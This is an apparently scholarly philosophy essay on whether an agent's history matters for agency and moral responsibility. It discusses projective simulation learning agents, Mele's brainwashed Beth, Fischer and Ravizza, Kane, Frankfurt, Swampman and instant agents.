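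McCall and Lowe propose a continuous process instead, in which Jane's probability of choosing Hawaii changes smoothly as she weighs her reasons. But continuity doesn't remove the chance either; it only spreads it over smaller steps. Suppose that, given everything up to now, Jane has a 45% probability of choosing Hawaii. The average of the probabilities she might have a moment from now, weighted by how likely each one is, must also be 45%. So if her probability can rise, it can also fall, and nothing up to now settles which it will do.

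Their account also relies on Jane's judgement of how much each reason should count, which is supposed to give her control of the process. But they accept that she might weigh the beach house differently in a replay, and an objector will want to know why she judged as she did this time. McCall and Lowe have made a good case that Jane would have acted for a reason either way, but they have not shown that anything about her settled which reason she acted on.

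### Why this path and not another?

Sekatskaya's *Beyond the Luck Problem* (2024) discusses a version of the luck objection, from Alfred Mele's 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, that doesn't rely on replays or frequencies. In this version, two possible worlds are exactly alike, agent included, until the moment of choice. In one the agent does A, and in the other she doesn't. Which world she ended up in seems to be just her luck, so it seems unfair to blame her for choosing wrongly. Müller and Briegel reply that the shared past may end a little before the action, and they are right about the cat. But, as with the replays, Mele can compare the worlds at the point where the paths first separate.

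Their better reply is that attribution requires an explanation, but not a *contrastive* one, which would show why one thing happened rather than another. If the past left both outcomes open, nothing in it settled which would happen, so demanding a full contrastive explanation before attributing an action rules out undetermined actions in advance. Müller and Briegel tell a joke about a mother who gives her son two ties and, when he wears one, asks what was wrong with the other. He may have had a good reason for wearing this tie and no reason against the other. In the same way, the cat walked away because it remembered being brushed off, even though it might have thought of the sunshine again and jumped.

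This shows that undetermined events can have explanations, but not that every event with an explanation is an action. Müller and Briegel mention Richard Feynman's example of an indeterministic bomb. Its explosion has a cause, although nothing guaranteed it, and nobody attributes the explosion to the bomb as an agent. The cat differs because the explanation of what it did includes considerations it acquired by living with this desk and this owner. If a cosmic ray had scrambled its memory and made it leap, we could explain the leap, but not by anything the cat had learned. That seems a good reason to attribute what it actually did to the cat, but not the leap caused by the cosmic ray.

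Alice has the same past in the replays where she lies as in those where she tells the truth, so her past can make either action hers but can't explain why she did one and not the other. Her past may still be enough for attribution, because an action can be mine without being the only one I could have performed. Praise and blame, which Müller and Briegel set aside, are harder to justify. If one Alice lies, another with an identical past tells the truth, and we blame only the one who lies, we are treating them differently because of a difference that their pasts don't explain.

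*On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2011), an earlier presentation of projective simulation, treats the agent's capacity to invent new clips as a source of freedom because simulation loosens the agent's connection with its own past. If so, the past cannot be all that makes an action the agent's own. The network makes new clips out of old ones, so history limits what the agent can invent. But two agents with the same history may invent different clips at random, and one may then do something the other would never have thought of.

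### Would imitation randomness do as well?

A *pseudo-random number generator* is a deterministic procedure whose output looks random. Ordinary computers use one to simulate an agent of this kind. Briegel and Müller accepted in 2015 that an agent with such a generator would behave much like a truly random one in most situations. It would also have the same clips and weights, and it could take the same paths through them. If the cat's jump is its own because of its path and its past, a pseudo-random cat's jump seems to be just as much its own.

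Briegel and Müller reply that the deterministic layer adds nothing to our understanding of what the agent does. They say the generator has only an accidental connection with the agent's development, whereas the random walk is part of what the agent is. That is a fair point about explanation. But if we can understand the agent without asking what produces the hops, it is hard to see why true randomness should make its actions any more its own.

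Müller and Briegel give two practical reasons to prefer genuine randomness to a pseudo-random substitute. The first is that cockroaches and flies escape predators by moving unpredictably, but their movements only need to be unpredictable to the predator. The second is that the substitute would rule out straightforward quantum versions of the model, which can deliberate faster, but faster deliberation doesn't affect whose action it is.

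None of this refutes their compatibility thesis, which requires only that indeterminism be harmless. They do suspect that free agency is impossible under determinism, but they base this on the consequence argument and others like it. The learning model gives no independent reason to think that free agency requires indeterminism.

### Two rescuers and a neural scanner

Sekatskaya asks the same question about people. She criticizes event-causal libertarianism, the view that reasons cause free actions without guaranteeing them. In Kane's version, a person is responsible only if she has made enough undetermined choices that shaped her character. Sekatskaya imagines two women, Carol and Linda, who each see a child drowning, hesitate because the water is cold and the current strong, and then jump in. They are psychologically indistinguishable and have felt equally torn over temptations all their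 lives. They differ only in that undetermined processes in Linda's brain resolved enough of those struggles, while all of Carol's happened to be resolved deterministically, though her brain was also capable of undetermined processes. On Kane's view, Linda deserves praise for the rescue and Carol doesn't.

She then supposes that every newborn receives a portable scanner that records its brain activity for life. Peter confesses to a crime, but his lawyer has the recordings analysed, finds that all of Peter's acts were predictable from earlier brain states, and persuades the jury to acquit him. If the law follows this precedent, it will punish people like Linda and excuse people like Carol because of something neither could notice or control. Sekatskaya thinks this would be unjust discrimination unless libertarians can justify it. She argues that solving the luck problem would not be enough,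 because that would show only that neural indeterminism is compatible with responsibility, not that responsibility requires it.

Müller and Briegel's thesis avoids this objection because it makes no claim about necessity. But a truly random agent and a pseudo-random one are very much like Linda and Carol, and anyone who thinks that only the truly random agent really acts still has to answer Sekatskaya. The relevant "history" also differs from the one in projective simulation. Carol may have learned everything that Linda learned, so a difference in learning cannot distinguish them.

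The published reviews of her paper disagree about how much it proves. Balaguer, one of her targets, objects in his 2024 review that the women differ in more than brain chemistry. Carol feels torn, so her conscious reasons don't settle what she does, and something outside her conscious thought must settle it. In the undetermined case, nothing outside conscious thought settles the choice. Our two artificial agents differ in the same way, since a number generator settles every hop for one of them. But the truly random agent's considerations don't settle its hops either, so it hasn't gained any control by being free of an outside influence.

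Balaguer adds that libertarians already have the justification she asks for, because every argument that responsibility is incompatible with determinism is a reason to treat the two women differently. Meixner (2024), in his review, goes further and argues that if determinism rules out responsibility, determinists are the ones who discriminate unjustly when they hold anyone responsible. Both replies will satisfy only those who already find the incompatibilist arguments convincing. Iunusov (2025), in his review, thinks that those arguments may be attractive because they are so abstract, and that Carol's case reveals a drawback that was hard to see before. If the arguments are right, Carol is no more responsible for saving the child than a rock would be.

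Sekatskaya's appeal to unfairness is also open to question. In his 2024 review, Barnes points out that we often punish some people and not others because of things beyond their control, such as a bad upbringing. He adds that society could keep punishing people like Carol as a deterrent, so the acquittals would not necessarily follow. Balaguer observes that things can seem the same to manipulated and unmanipulated people, yet most of us would still treat them differently. So the same feeling from the inside does not prove that Carol and Linda deserve the same treatment. It is still reasonable to ask why this particular difference should matter, and the reviewers mostly answer with the consequence argument.

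A libertarian can avoid the case altogether in two ways. Iunusov suggests claiming that brains always settle torn choices by undetermined processes, so that nobody like Carol could exist. Scientists could then test the theory by looking for a counterexample. Sekatskaya had already responded to a similar idea. She replied that a law of nature might rule out such people, but it would not tell us whether it would be right to treat them differently if they existed. Moore, in his 2024 review, agrees with Sekatskaya that indeterminism doesn't help Linda if her decisions are completely caused by neural processes she can't control. He thinks Linda's reasoning, or Linda herself, must make a separate causal contribution. Müller and Briegel's account doesn't require the agent to have any special causal power, though they could say that the considerations along the cat's path already make the contribution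 Moore wants.

### The 2025 book

Briegel and Müller develop the argument at book length in *Projective Simulation in Action* (2025), where they describe agents as "persisting physical entities endowed with active capacities". This persistence supports the appeal to history, because a past can be an agent's own only if the same agent has lasted through it. They had already insisted in their 2018 paper that an action involves a lasting agent as well as an event.

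*Projective simulation in action* also has chapters on quantum mechanics, phenomenology (the study of experience as we live through it) and QBism (an interpretation of quantum mechanics that gives agents a central role). Briegel and Müller call indeterminism a key resource for agency in general, but allow that human agency may work in some other way. *Can a quantum system have agency?* (Schmidtke 2025), a notice from Müller's university, reports that they see quantum indeterminism as key to genuine agency and ask whether artificial systems could act too. If "key" means "necessary", this is a much stronger claim than the compatibility they argued for in 2018. It would also mean that a program running projective simulation on pseudo-random numbers could learn from its past and deliberate just as the cat does, yet never do anything of its own.

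## The view that responsibility requires the right kind of history

Müller and Briegel use an agent's past to explain how an undetermined action can still be the agent's own. Historicists make the stronger claim that two agents can be in the same internal condition and do the same thing, yet only one of them be responsible, because they came to be that way differently. Compatibilists and libertarians can both hold this view, so it doesn't depend on whether the future is open.

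### Ann and Beth

The best-known case for historicism first appeared in Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells a later version. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy. Beth has thought critically about her reasons for this for years, and she is confident that long days in the office would ruin a life she finds rich and varied.

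The dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out why Ann gets so much done, and they attribute it to her unusual hierarchy of values. He then hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same hierarchy and wipe out every value that competes with it. Beth is now Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respect. One evening she stays late at the office to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

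Ann seems responsible for her long evenings, while Beth does not. But any test that looks only at what they now want, value and can do must give the same result for both. Historicists conclude that such tests leave something out. Reviewing a manuscript is a mild example. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) also describes an exceptionally nice person who has worked hard to become nice. Manipulators give her a ruthless killer's values overnight, and she acts on them the next morning.

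To test whether we excuse Beth only because we would rather blame the dean, Mele replaces the dean with a brain tumour that changes her values. He expects most readers who excused her before to excuse her again. This is a prediction, not a survey result, but it is plausible, and he points to a real patient whose tumour caused paedophilia that disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour.

Beth's history differs from Ann's in several ways, so we can't tell from the story what Beth's lacks. Ann presumably learned to love the work by doing it. She probably came to see herself as answerable for how she spent her time, and sometimes chose philosophy when she was tempted by something else. And nobody tampered with her values. Historicists disagree about which of these differences matters.

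### Learning and control

Räz thinks that learning matters, and that it matters even for agency, before any question of praise or blame comes up. He calls his thesis "No Agency Without Learning". An agent needs control over what it does, control requires that the mechanism behind its behaviour belong to it, and an agent comes to own a mechanism only by learning. He defends this by comparing four kinds of defender in the invasion game, in which arrows announce where the attacker will go:

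- A hard-wired defender always goes the way the arrow points. It blocks every attack until the attacker inverts the arrows, and then it blocks none.
- A random defender goes left or right with equal probability and never changes. It blocks half the attacks.
- A history-dependent defender tries one move for each arrow, keeps it if it earns a reward and switches if it doesn't. After the inversion it misses once for each arrow and then blocks everything again.
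- A projective simulation defender starts at random and builds up weights from its rewards.

Räz counts only the last of these, the projective simulation defender, as a candidate agent. He excludes the other two because designers determined everything the hard-wired defender does and the random one acts by chance. Even the projective simulation defender's first few moves don't count as its own actions, because they result from a random source and starting weights its designers chose. Later, its weights come from its own interactions with the attacker. Räz argues that we can then treat them as simple reasons that belong to the defender, although this is still a very rudimentary kind of agency.

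The history-dependent defender is the hard case because its moves depend on its past and it recovers from the inversion faster than the learner does. Räz argues that it is a mere database, not an agent, because its designers foresaw every possible history and stored a response to each one. He concludes that an agent's past must change the mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, not just affect the outputs. The database only looks up past inputs, and its mechanism stays the same.

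This distinction is less clear than it looks. The third defender could replace its database with two bits of memory, one for each arrow, and a rule that flips that arrow's bit after a failure. Those bits would change through contact with the attacker, just as weights do. Conversely, a large enough database could replace the learner. Each round has eight possible combinations of arrow, move and reward, so a table of the learner's move probabilities after every possible 250-round history would need about 10²²⁶ rows. The table would behave exactly as the learner does, so if only one of them is an agent, the reason must lie in how it produces its behaviour.

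A better reason to treat them differently is how much the designers had to know. The switching rule works well because the designers knew that one of the two moves is always right. Suppose the attacker goes where the arrow points only 80% of the time. In the long run, the switching defender will follow the arrow in 80% of rounds, because it switches after every failure. A projective simulation defender that never forgets will follow the arrow more and more often, approaching 100% of rounds, because failures don't reduce the weight built up by earlier rewards. Its designers didn't need to know how reliable the arrows were.

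Räz makes a similar point with a maze that has 46 open cells and a reward only at the goal. A hard-wired agent could search the whole maze, find the goal, and from then on look up the shortest route in a stored list. But its designers would have to store a route for every possible goal, and if walls can stand anywhere, the number of possible mazes grows exponentially with the number of cells. A projective simulation agent learns a route without being given one. At first it takes several hundred steps to reach the goal, but eventually it needs only about 15, close to the minimum of 14.

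On this reading, an agent owns its behaviour more fully the more its own experience, rather than its makers' foresight, explains what it does. Räz accepts that the designers of a basic projective simulation agent still control a good deal, including its learning rule and the connections available to it. Versions that can add clips to their own network take over more of that control.

He also accepts an odd consequence of his thesis, which is that whether something is an agent would depend partly on how fast its surroundings change. If a defender deliberates so slowly that the attacker changes its signals before the defender has learned anything, then on his view the defender never acts, although an identical one does act when its attacker changes signals more slowly.

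### Learning and meaning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gave learning a different role. He distinguished the *triggering cause* of a movement, which explains why it happens now, from its *structuring cause*, which explains why the trigger produces this movement rather than another. When a trained defender sees a left arrow and goes left, the arrow is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is the series of rewards that strengthened the connection between seeing the arrow and going left.

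Dretske used this distinction to explain how what a state means can make a difference to what an agent does:

1. An internal state occurs reliably when something is the case in the world. The defender's left-arrow clip becomes active when the attacker is about to go left.
2. Because of that link, a movement that follows the state tends to succeed, and learning connects the two. Going left earns rewards, so that connection grows stronger.
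3. From then on, the fact that the state indicates an attack on the left helps to explain why the state makes the defender go left.

A thermostat also contains a part that indicates the temperature, but an engineer connected that part to the furnace because of what it indicates. The thermostat learned nothing. Learning therefore gives an agent reasons of its own, while the only reasons behind the thermostat's behavior are the engineer's.

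When the defender in the invasion game keeps following the arrows after their meaning is inverted, we can explain its mistake only by mentioning what the arrows used to mean. But the same weights would have produced the same movement however they came about, so we need a further argument to show that responsibility depends on their origin.

Dretske's condition is also easy to meet. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples with the right answers attached, meet it just as reinforcement learners do, because both learn to produce their outputs selectively in response to inputs. But he counts only the reinforcement learners as agents, because their training is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what it helps to bring about. A projective simulation agent learns from rewards, so it counts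 as an agent by this criterion, while a program that learned to label photographs from a list of correct labels does not.

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, apply Dretske's distinction to living things. They want to show that a whole organism can cause what it does, without anything mysterious, when it would be tempting to give all the credit to some part of its brain. They propose eight criteria, each of which an organism can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

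- It keeps itself physically distinct from its surroundings.
- It persists through time.
- It is active from within.
- Its parts depend on one another.
- Its smallest physical details do not fix what happens next.
- Different low-level arrangements can realise the same higher-level pattern.
- It has *historicity*, meaning that its past has shaped how it responds.
- Things can be good or bad for it as a whole.

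History turns a pattern of neural activity into a reason. A pattern of firing in one group of neurons affects behaviour only if other neurons respond to it. According to Potter and Mitchell, they respond because of what the pattern means to the organism, and it has that meaning because of past encounters with the world. A complete description of the brain at one instant would therefore leave out part of the explanation of what the organism does.

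For Potter and Mitchell, this past includes evolution. A bacterium swims towards a food chemical because its ancestors did better when they swam that way, and in this sense the chemical means something good to it. Dretske did not accept inherited wiring as a source of an individual's reasons, because he thought natural selection explains why there are bacteria with this wiring but not why this particular bacterium has it. The disagreement matters for newborns. On Räz's view, an hour-old foal has hardly begun to be an agent, while Potter and Mitchell can say that it already has some reasons, inherited from its ancestors.

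For responsibility, however, the individual's own past must matter more than evolutionary history. Evolutionary history does not distinguish Ann from Beth, because brainwashing does not change anyone's ancestors. Potter and Mitchell do not deny this. They take agent causation to be necessary but not sufficient for free will, and they allow that most of an organism's reasons are unconscious.

An agent's past can also give it reasons even if the agent did not bring that past about on purpose. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) keeps the eight criteria but denies that developing organisms literally and purposively control their own development. Two further versions of historicism therefore give the agent a more active part in its history.

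### Taking responsibility

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed one of them in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They hold that a responsible agent has *guidance control*, which means that the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and that responds, to a moderate degree, to reasons. Agents make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This has three conditions:

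1. The agent sees that its choices and actions have effects in the world.
2. It sees itself as a fair target for the *reactive attitudes*, such as gratitude and resentment, when it acts from that mechanism.
3. It bases these beliefs on its evidence in an appropriate way.

A child who grabs a toy and watches a playmate cry gets evidence for the first belief. When a parent scolds him, he gets evidence for the second. The commuter who shoves people on the bus presumably learned both lessons long ago. Fischer and Ravizza (2000) explained in *Replies*, answering a query from the philosopher Michael Bratman, that responsibility is historical on their account because an agent must already have gone through this process. The book had said that *taking* responsibility was the historical notion. They corrected that sentence, but Mele still quotes the original.

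Fischer and Ravizza illustrate the view with Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly gives her "pro-life" preferences, which respond to reasons as well as anyone's. They judge that Mary is not responsible when she first acts on these preferences, because she hasn't yet taken responsibility for the new mechanism. She could do so later, for instance by finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. By the same reasoning, Beth could eventually come to own her new devotion to philosophy.

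Bratman objected that the surgeon may have done something terrible and still have produced a responsible agent. In response, Fischer and Ravizza rely mainly on their intuition that Mary's choice isn't really hers, and they admit that intuitions about such cases are unstable. They also admit to having no worked-out theory of when two mechanisms count as the same. This gap is serious because one could say that Mary is still using the practical reasoning she took responsibility for years ago, only with different preferences. They reply that reasoning from implanted preferences is a different kind of mechanism. But if it counts as different only because of where the preferences came from, they are assuming that origins matter, which is what Bratman doubts.

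Fischer and Ravizza rely on origins again when they compare Fred with Judith. Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he hasn't left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, though he would go out if the house were on fire. Judith, who has always been peaceful, hits a friend after scientists implant a strong but resistible urge to do so. Only an extreme reason would make either of them act differently. Yet Fischer and Ravizza hold that Fred is responsible for staying at home, though perhaps not blameworthy, and that Judith is not responsible for the attack. They assume that Fred's phobia grew in him in a way that made it his, even though he may not have been responsible for developing it.

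Phil causes more trouble for Fischer and Ravizza's three conditions. He is kind and gives his time to good causes, but he believes on philosophical grounds that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame. Fischer and Ravizza say that he is not responsible for what he does, because he doesn't see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. They compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and takes no active part in where the boat goes. The comparison is strained, because Phil does direct his own life and doubts only whether anyone deserves praise or blame for what they do.

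Mele uses the example of Phil to argue against the third condition. Surgeons implant in Phil overnight the belief that he is a fair target for praise and blame after all. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and this time he takes some credit for it. His new belief doesn't rest on evidence from his past, so the third condition implies that he is not responsible. Mele says it would be hard to convince most readers of this, probably because Phil's generosity has the right kind of history even though his belief about himself does not. This suggests that historicists should care more about the origin of an agent's values than about the origin of its view of itself.

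### Earlier choices

History can also matter because it contains earlier actions for which the agent was responsible. A driver who is too drunk to control his car can be responsible for killing a pedestrian because he was responsible for getting drunk. Philosophers call this *tracing*. If someone had secretly drugged him instead, he might have been just as unable to control the car but not responsible for the death.

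Bratman accepted such cases but denied that they support historicism in general. They show that an agent's past can make up for control that is missing now, but not that someone who has full control now also needs a past to be responsible. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the cases are not decisive, but they think it would be odd if history mattered only where control is missing. That doesn't seem so odd, because when a driver has lost control, we look back to the last time he had it, and we don't need to look back if he has it now.

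Robert Kane, the libertarian whose view Sekatskaya criticized, gave tracing a much larger role in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996). He argued that *ultimate responsibility* for an action requires some responsibility for anything that was sufficient to bring it about. If your character guarantees that you will do something, you are ultimately responsible for doing it only if your earlier choices helped to form that character. Martin Luther supposedly said of his break with the Church that he could do no other. On Kane's view, Luther could still be responsible, provided he had made himself into such a man.

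Those earlier choices can't all have come from a character that guaranteed them, or responsibility for each would require a still earlier choice, without end. Kane therefore held that some of them must have been undetermined. He called these *self-forming actions* and said they happen when people are torn about what to do. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She tries both to make herself stop and help and to make herself go on. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for a reason of her own, and the choice will help shape the person she becomes.

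This resembles projective simulation, in which an undetermined action can change the odds of later ones. But the cat was not trying to shape its character. Kane requires the agent to be responsible for the choices that form its character.

Kane also makes his demand for a history conditional. A person's first self-forming action has no sufficient cause in her character, so she doesn't need an earlier one to be responsible for it. She needs the right past only for what she later does out of settled character. Kane can therefore explain the difference between Ann and Beth if Ann's devotion to philosophy comes from her own choices, since Beth's comes from the dean's. But his account works only if the first self-forming actions are more than luck, and impossibilists deny that any such starting point could make a person truly responsible.

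### A past that an agent must not have

Mele thinks that historicists can manage with much less. His idea, in its simplest form, is that nobody must have installed the agent's values by a route that bypassed her capacity to evaluate and control them. She doesn't need to have learned, believed or chosen anything in particular. In the detailed version, an agent is not responsible for an action if four things are true:

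1. For years, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he isn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values and made the action attractive to him.
4. Because of the change, either he can't bring himself to do otherwise, in the sense in which Luther supposedly could not, or he can do so only by drawing on implanted values that are radically unlike the old ones.

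The nice person who wakes up with a killer's values fits this description well. Beth may not, because her old values might have allowed her at least to feel like reviewing a manuscript one evening. If so, the detailed condition does not settle her case, since it covers only agents who meet all four parts.

Mele keeps the claim modest deliberately. If responsibility required some earlier action, no possible agent could be responsible for its first one. He isn't willing to rule out such responsibility for an imagined agent that comes into existence fully formed. He adds that merely requiring at least one earlier action would tell us very little about responsibility.

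Young children are a hard case for Mele's condition. Mickey is a nice little boy who is just reaching the age at which he can be responsible for anything. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. He wasn't yet responsible for his old values, so he doesn't meet the second clause and the condition does not excuse him. Mele still thinks it would be unfair to blame him, because Mickey had already learned from the results of his behaviour and so had some small influence on what he valued. The new values are also very different from the old ones, and he would probably not have been unkind without them.

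The philosopher Michael McKenna disagrees about cases like this. He argues that the values a child starts with are a matter of dumb luck, so it can't matter whether they came from an upbringing or from manipulators. But if Mickey had begun to adjust his old values in light of experience, they were not only a matter of luck. This is the best support the case gives the idea of historical identity. Learning can make values partly a child's own before he is responsible for anything, and someone who overwrites those values takes something from him.

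Cyr argues that if children can be responsible for their first responsible actions, even though luck alone gave them their characters, then luck in one's character doesn't rule out responsibility. He sees no relevant difference between such a child and Beth. He thinks Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann, because Beth had less control over the values that led her to do it. Her responsibility can grow as she reflects on her new values and reshapes them.

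Cyr supports this with the example of a despicable man who undergoes a sudden religious conversion, finds he has new values and does something good. It seems right to give him some credit, but less than we would give someone who had worked at becoming good. A historicist who gives Beth no credit must either give the convert none or explain why conversion differs from brainwashing. The idea that responsibility comes in degrees fits the convert well, but it is harder to accept for the nice person who becomes a killer overnight, since Cyr's view seems to leave her with some responsibility for the killing.

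### How a simple learning agent measures up

A trained defender in the invasion game meets the conditions that concern learning, at least in a simple way. It fails Fischer and Ravizza's condition, which requires beliefs about itself, and Kane's, which requires earlier choices for which it was responsible. It satisfies Mele's condition, but only because it was never responsible for any values that a manipulator could replace. It would satisfy that condition even if someone had typed in all its weights the night before. Mele's condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so satisfying it doesn't make the defender responsible.

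| Account | What the agent's history must be like | Does a simple projective simulation agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Räz | The agent has acquired control by learning from its surroundings | Yes, in a rudimentary way, once rewards have changed its weights |
| Dretske | Learning has connected an internal state to a movement because of what the state indicates | Yes, once it has learned what the arrows mean |
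| Potter and Mitchell | Evolution or learning has given its internal states a meaning for the whole agent | Partly: rewards shape its responses, but its survival doesn't depend on them |
| Fischer and Ravizza | It has come to see itself, on good evidence, as an agent and a fair target of praise and blame | No: it has no beliefs about itself |
| Kane | Where its character settles what it does, earlier free choices helped to form that character | No: its random steps are not efforts to resolve a conflict |
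| Mele | Recent manipulation has not replaced long-standing values for which it was responsible | Yes, but trivially: it never had such values |

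## The view that only the agent's present state matters

Suppose a defender in the invasion game forgets nothing and has blocked twenty attacks, ten after each arrow. For each arrow, it now has a weight of 11 on the correct move and 1 on the other. An engineer then builds a second defender, which has never seen an arrow, and gives it the same four weights. When the second defender blocks an attack, is the block any less its own doing than if it had been trained?

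On the present-state view, also called structuralism, a difference in history alone does not make one agent responsible and another not. Suppose only one of two defenders was trained, but both now follow an arrow with a probability of 11/12. One more reward would raise that probability to 12/13 for each, and if the attacker inverted the arrows, both would take equally long, on average, to adapt. Their moves may differ because every hop is random, but nobody could tell from their behaviour which one was trained. Mautner and colleagues describe learning in projective simulation as change in the network of clips, so an engineer who copies the network copies everything the training achieved. In versions with tags or a fading glow, she would have to copy those too.

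### How the present state screens off the past

Statisticians say that a state *screens off* the past if, once we know the state, the past tells us nothing more about what will happen next. Let A be an agent's action, I its input, S its internal state and H its history. Then

P(A | I, S, H) = P(A | I, S)

This holds for both defenders, and it should hold for people too, provided that S includes everything about them that affects how they respond. The argument for the present-state view builds on it:

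1. An agent's input and internal state fix how likely it is to deliberate in one way or another, and how likely it is to perform each action. Its past adds nothing to this.
2. Two agents with the same input and internal state therefore have the same desires to weigh, the same chance of noticing a reason to stop, and the same control over what they do.
3. Responsibility for an action depends only on how the agent deliberates and what control it has when it acts.
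4. So if two agents in the same state do the same thing in the same way, they are equally responsible for it, whatever their pasts.

On this view, the past matters only through its effects on the agent's present state. It can still matter a great deal, since the trained defender would be useless without its training.

The order of the twenty arrows makes no difference to the trained defender's weights, so it would be odd if its ownership of a move depended on that order. Historicists can accept this by saying that only the kind of history matters, and that the defender learned from the arrows whatever their order. The copied defender is a harder case for them because it has learned nothing.

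A historicist can accept the first two steps and reject the third. Some properties depend on a thing's origin, even though that origin makes no difference to what the thing can do now. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even if every shop accepts it. Other properties, such as being strong enough to lift a suitcase, depend only on the present. The screening-off argument does not show which kind of property responsibility is. It does mean that historicists can't defend their view by claiming that the right past gives an agent better control, because a duplicate without that past would have the same control.

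The argument also suggests that, in Briegel and Müller's account, the path through memory makes the jump the cat's own, while the cat's history explains how the memory came to be there. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) quotes an earlier remark by Briegel that memory allows an agent to relate its actions to its past. A copied cat can't do this, because another cat spent those months on the desk. But its excitation can take the same path through the same clips. If it sits on the keyboard, its owner will still try to teach it not to, so it acts by the test that Müller and Briegel use to tell actions from shedding hair.

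### Frankfurt and the manipulated person

Harry Frankfurt, who introduced the example of Jones and Black, also gave the present-state view its best-known form. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he distinguished desires to do things from desires about which desires to act on. He imagined two addicts with equally irresistible cravings. One wishes his craving would not move him to act. The other is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. When the willing addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire he *identifies* with, and Frankfurt thought he could be morally responsible for taking it even though he could not have resisted.

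In this account, it doesn't matter how the craving arose. In a passage Mele quotes, Frankfurt writes that the causes of a person's actions, and of his identification with the desires behind them, are irrelevant.

Frankfurt accepted what this implies about manipulation. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, quotes his 1975 discussion of a devil, or a neurologist, who controls someone's mind. If the devil keeps adjusting his subject's thoughts, she does not act freely. But if he gives her a stable character and then stops interfering, Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that she may act freely and be morally responsible. The screening-off argument explains why he drew the line there. While the devil is still interfering, her actions depend on his next adjustment as well as on her own state. Once he stops, her responses come from her state, as other people's do. On this view,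 once the brainwashers stop interfering with Beth, she is as responsible as Ann for staying late at the office.

*Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr 2018) uses Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful" to defend Frankfurt against the objection that manipulated people are obviously unfree. Egan's narrator loses the ability to feel happiness after treatment for a brain tumour. Years later he gets a neural implant, based on the brains of thousands of dead people, that lets him choose how much he enjoys each thing. None of his new tastes grew out of his own life, but it is hard to believe that he can never act freely again.

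The nice person who wakes up with a killer's values is a harder case, because Frankfurt's view allows that she may be responsible for a murder on her first morning. He could reply that her manipulators are responsible too, and that we may pity her as well as blame her. A present-state theorist could also reject Frankfurt's emphasis on identification. The dissertation *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History* holds that people are responsible if, when they act, they have the capacities to recognise reasons and to act on them. On this account, the killer's present condition excuses her if her new values have left her unable to see any reason against murder, but not if she sees the reasons clearly and kills anyway.

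### Swampman and other agents without a past

Some thought experiments involve *instant agents*, who come into existence fully formed and have no past. Donald Davidson described the best-known one in "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

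Suppose Swampman shoves someone on the bus home. If responsibility requires a certain past, he is not responsible, even though he acts exactly as Davidson would have. He could apologise, explain why he was in a hurry and resolve to behave better. People who met him would treat him as responsible, and his behaviour would never give them a reason to stop.

Davidson himself denied that Swampman shared his mental states. In his view, Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by the word "house" because he never learned it from dealing with houses and with people who talked about them. Davidson did not see how Swampman could have any thoughts. If Davidson is right, the two are physically identical but not in the same psychological condition, and Swampman can't have shoved anyone for a reason.

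This reply gives learning a positive role, since an agent would need a past to have reasons. But it is hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts, and even on Davidson's view he may not lack them for long, because he starts dealing with real houses and people as soon as he leaves the swamp. The reply also gives no reason to excuse Beth, who has spent her whole life among the things her words refer to.

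It does not clearly separate the two defenders either. The copied defender goes left at a left arrow because its weights reflect that the attacker once went left after left arrows, although that happened to the other defender. A closer match for Swampman would be a defender whose engineer typed in random numbers and happened to get 11, 1, 1 and 11. Nothing about the attacker would then explain why it follows the arrows. But after ten rewards for following the left arrow, its weight for that move would be 21, and ten of those points would come from its own experience.

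In "Born Yesterday" (1999), David Zimmerman discussed *personal autonomy*, or self-government, in agents without a past. Autonomy is not quite the same as responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes that someone may govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, and so might not be to blame for doing wrong. An instant agent might therefore be autonomous but not responsible, though one with an ordinary adult's understanding of right and wrong would not have that excuse.

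### McKenna's defence

Michael McKenna used an instant agent to argue that compatibilists in particular have little reason to insist on history. In a 2004 paper, he imagined a god who creates a woman, Suzie Instant, as a psychological twin of an ordinary woman, Suzie Normal. Suzie Instant seems to remember a childhood that never happened. Suppose determinism is true and both women do the same thing for the same reasons. Events before Suzie Normal's birth, together with the laws of nature, settled her character. A compatibilist who thinks Suzie Normal can still be responsible has to explain why it is worse to get one's character from a god.

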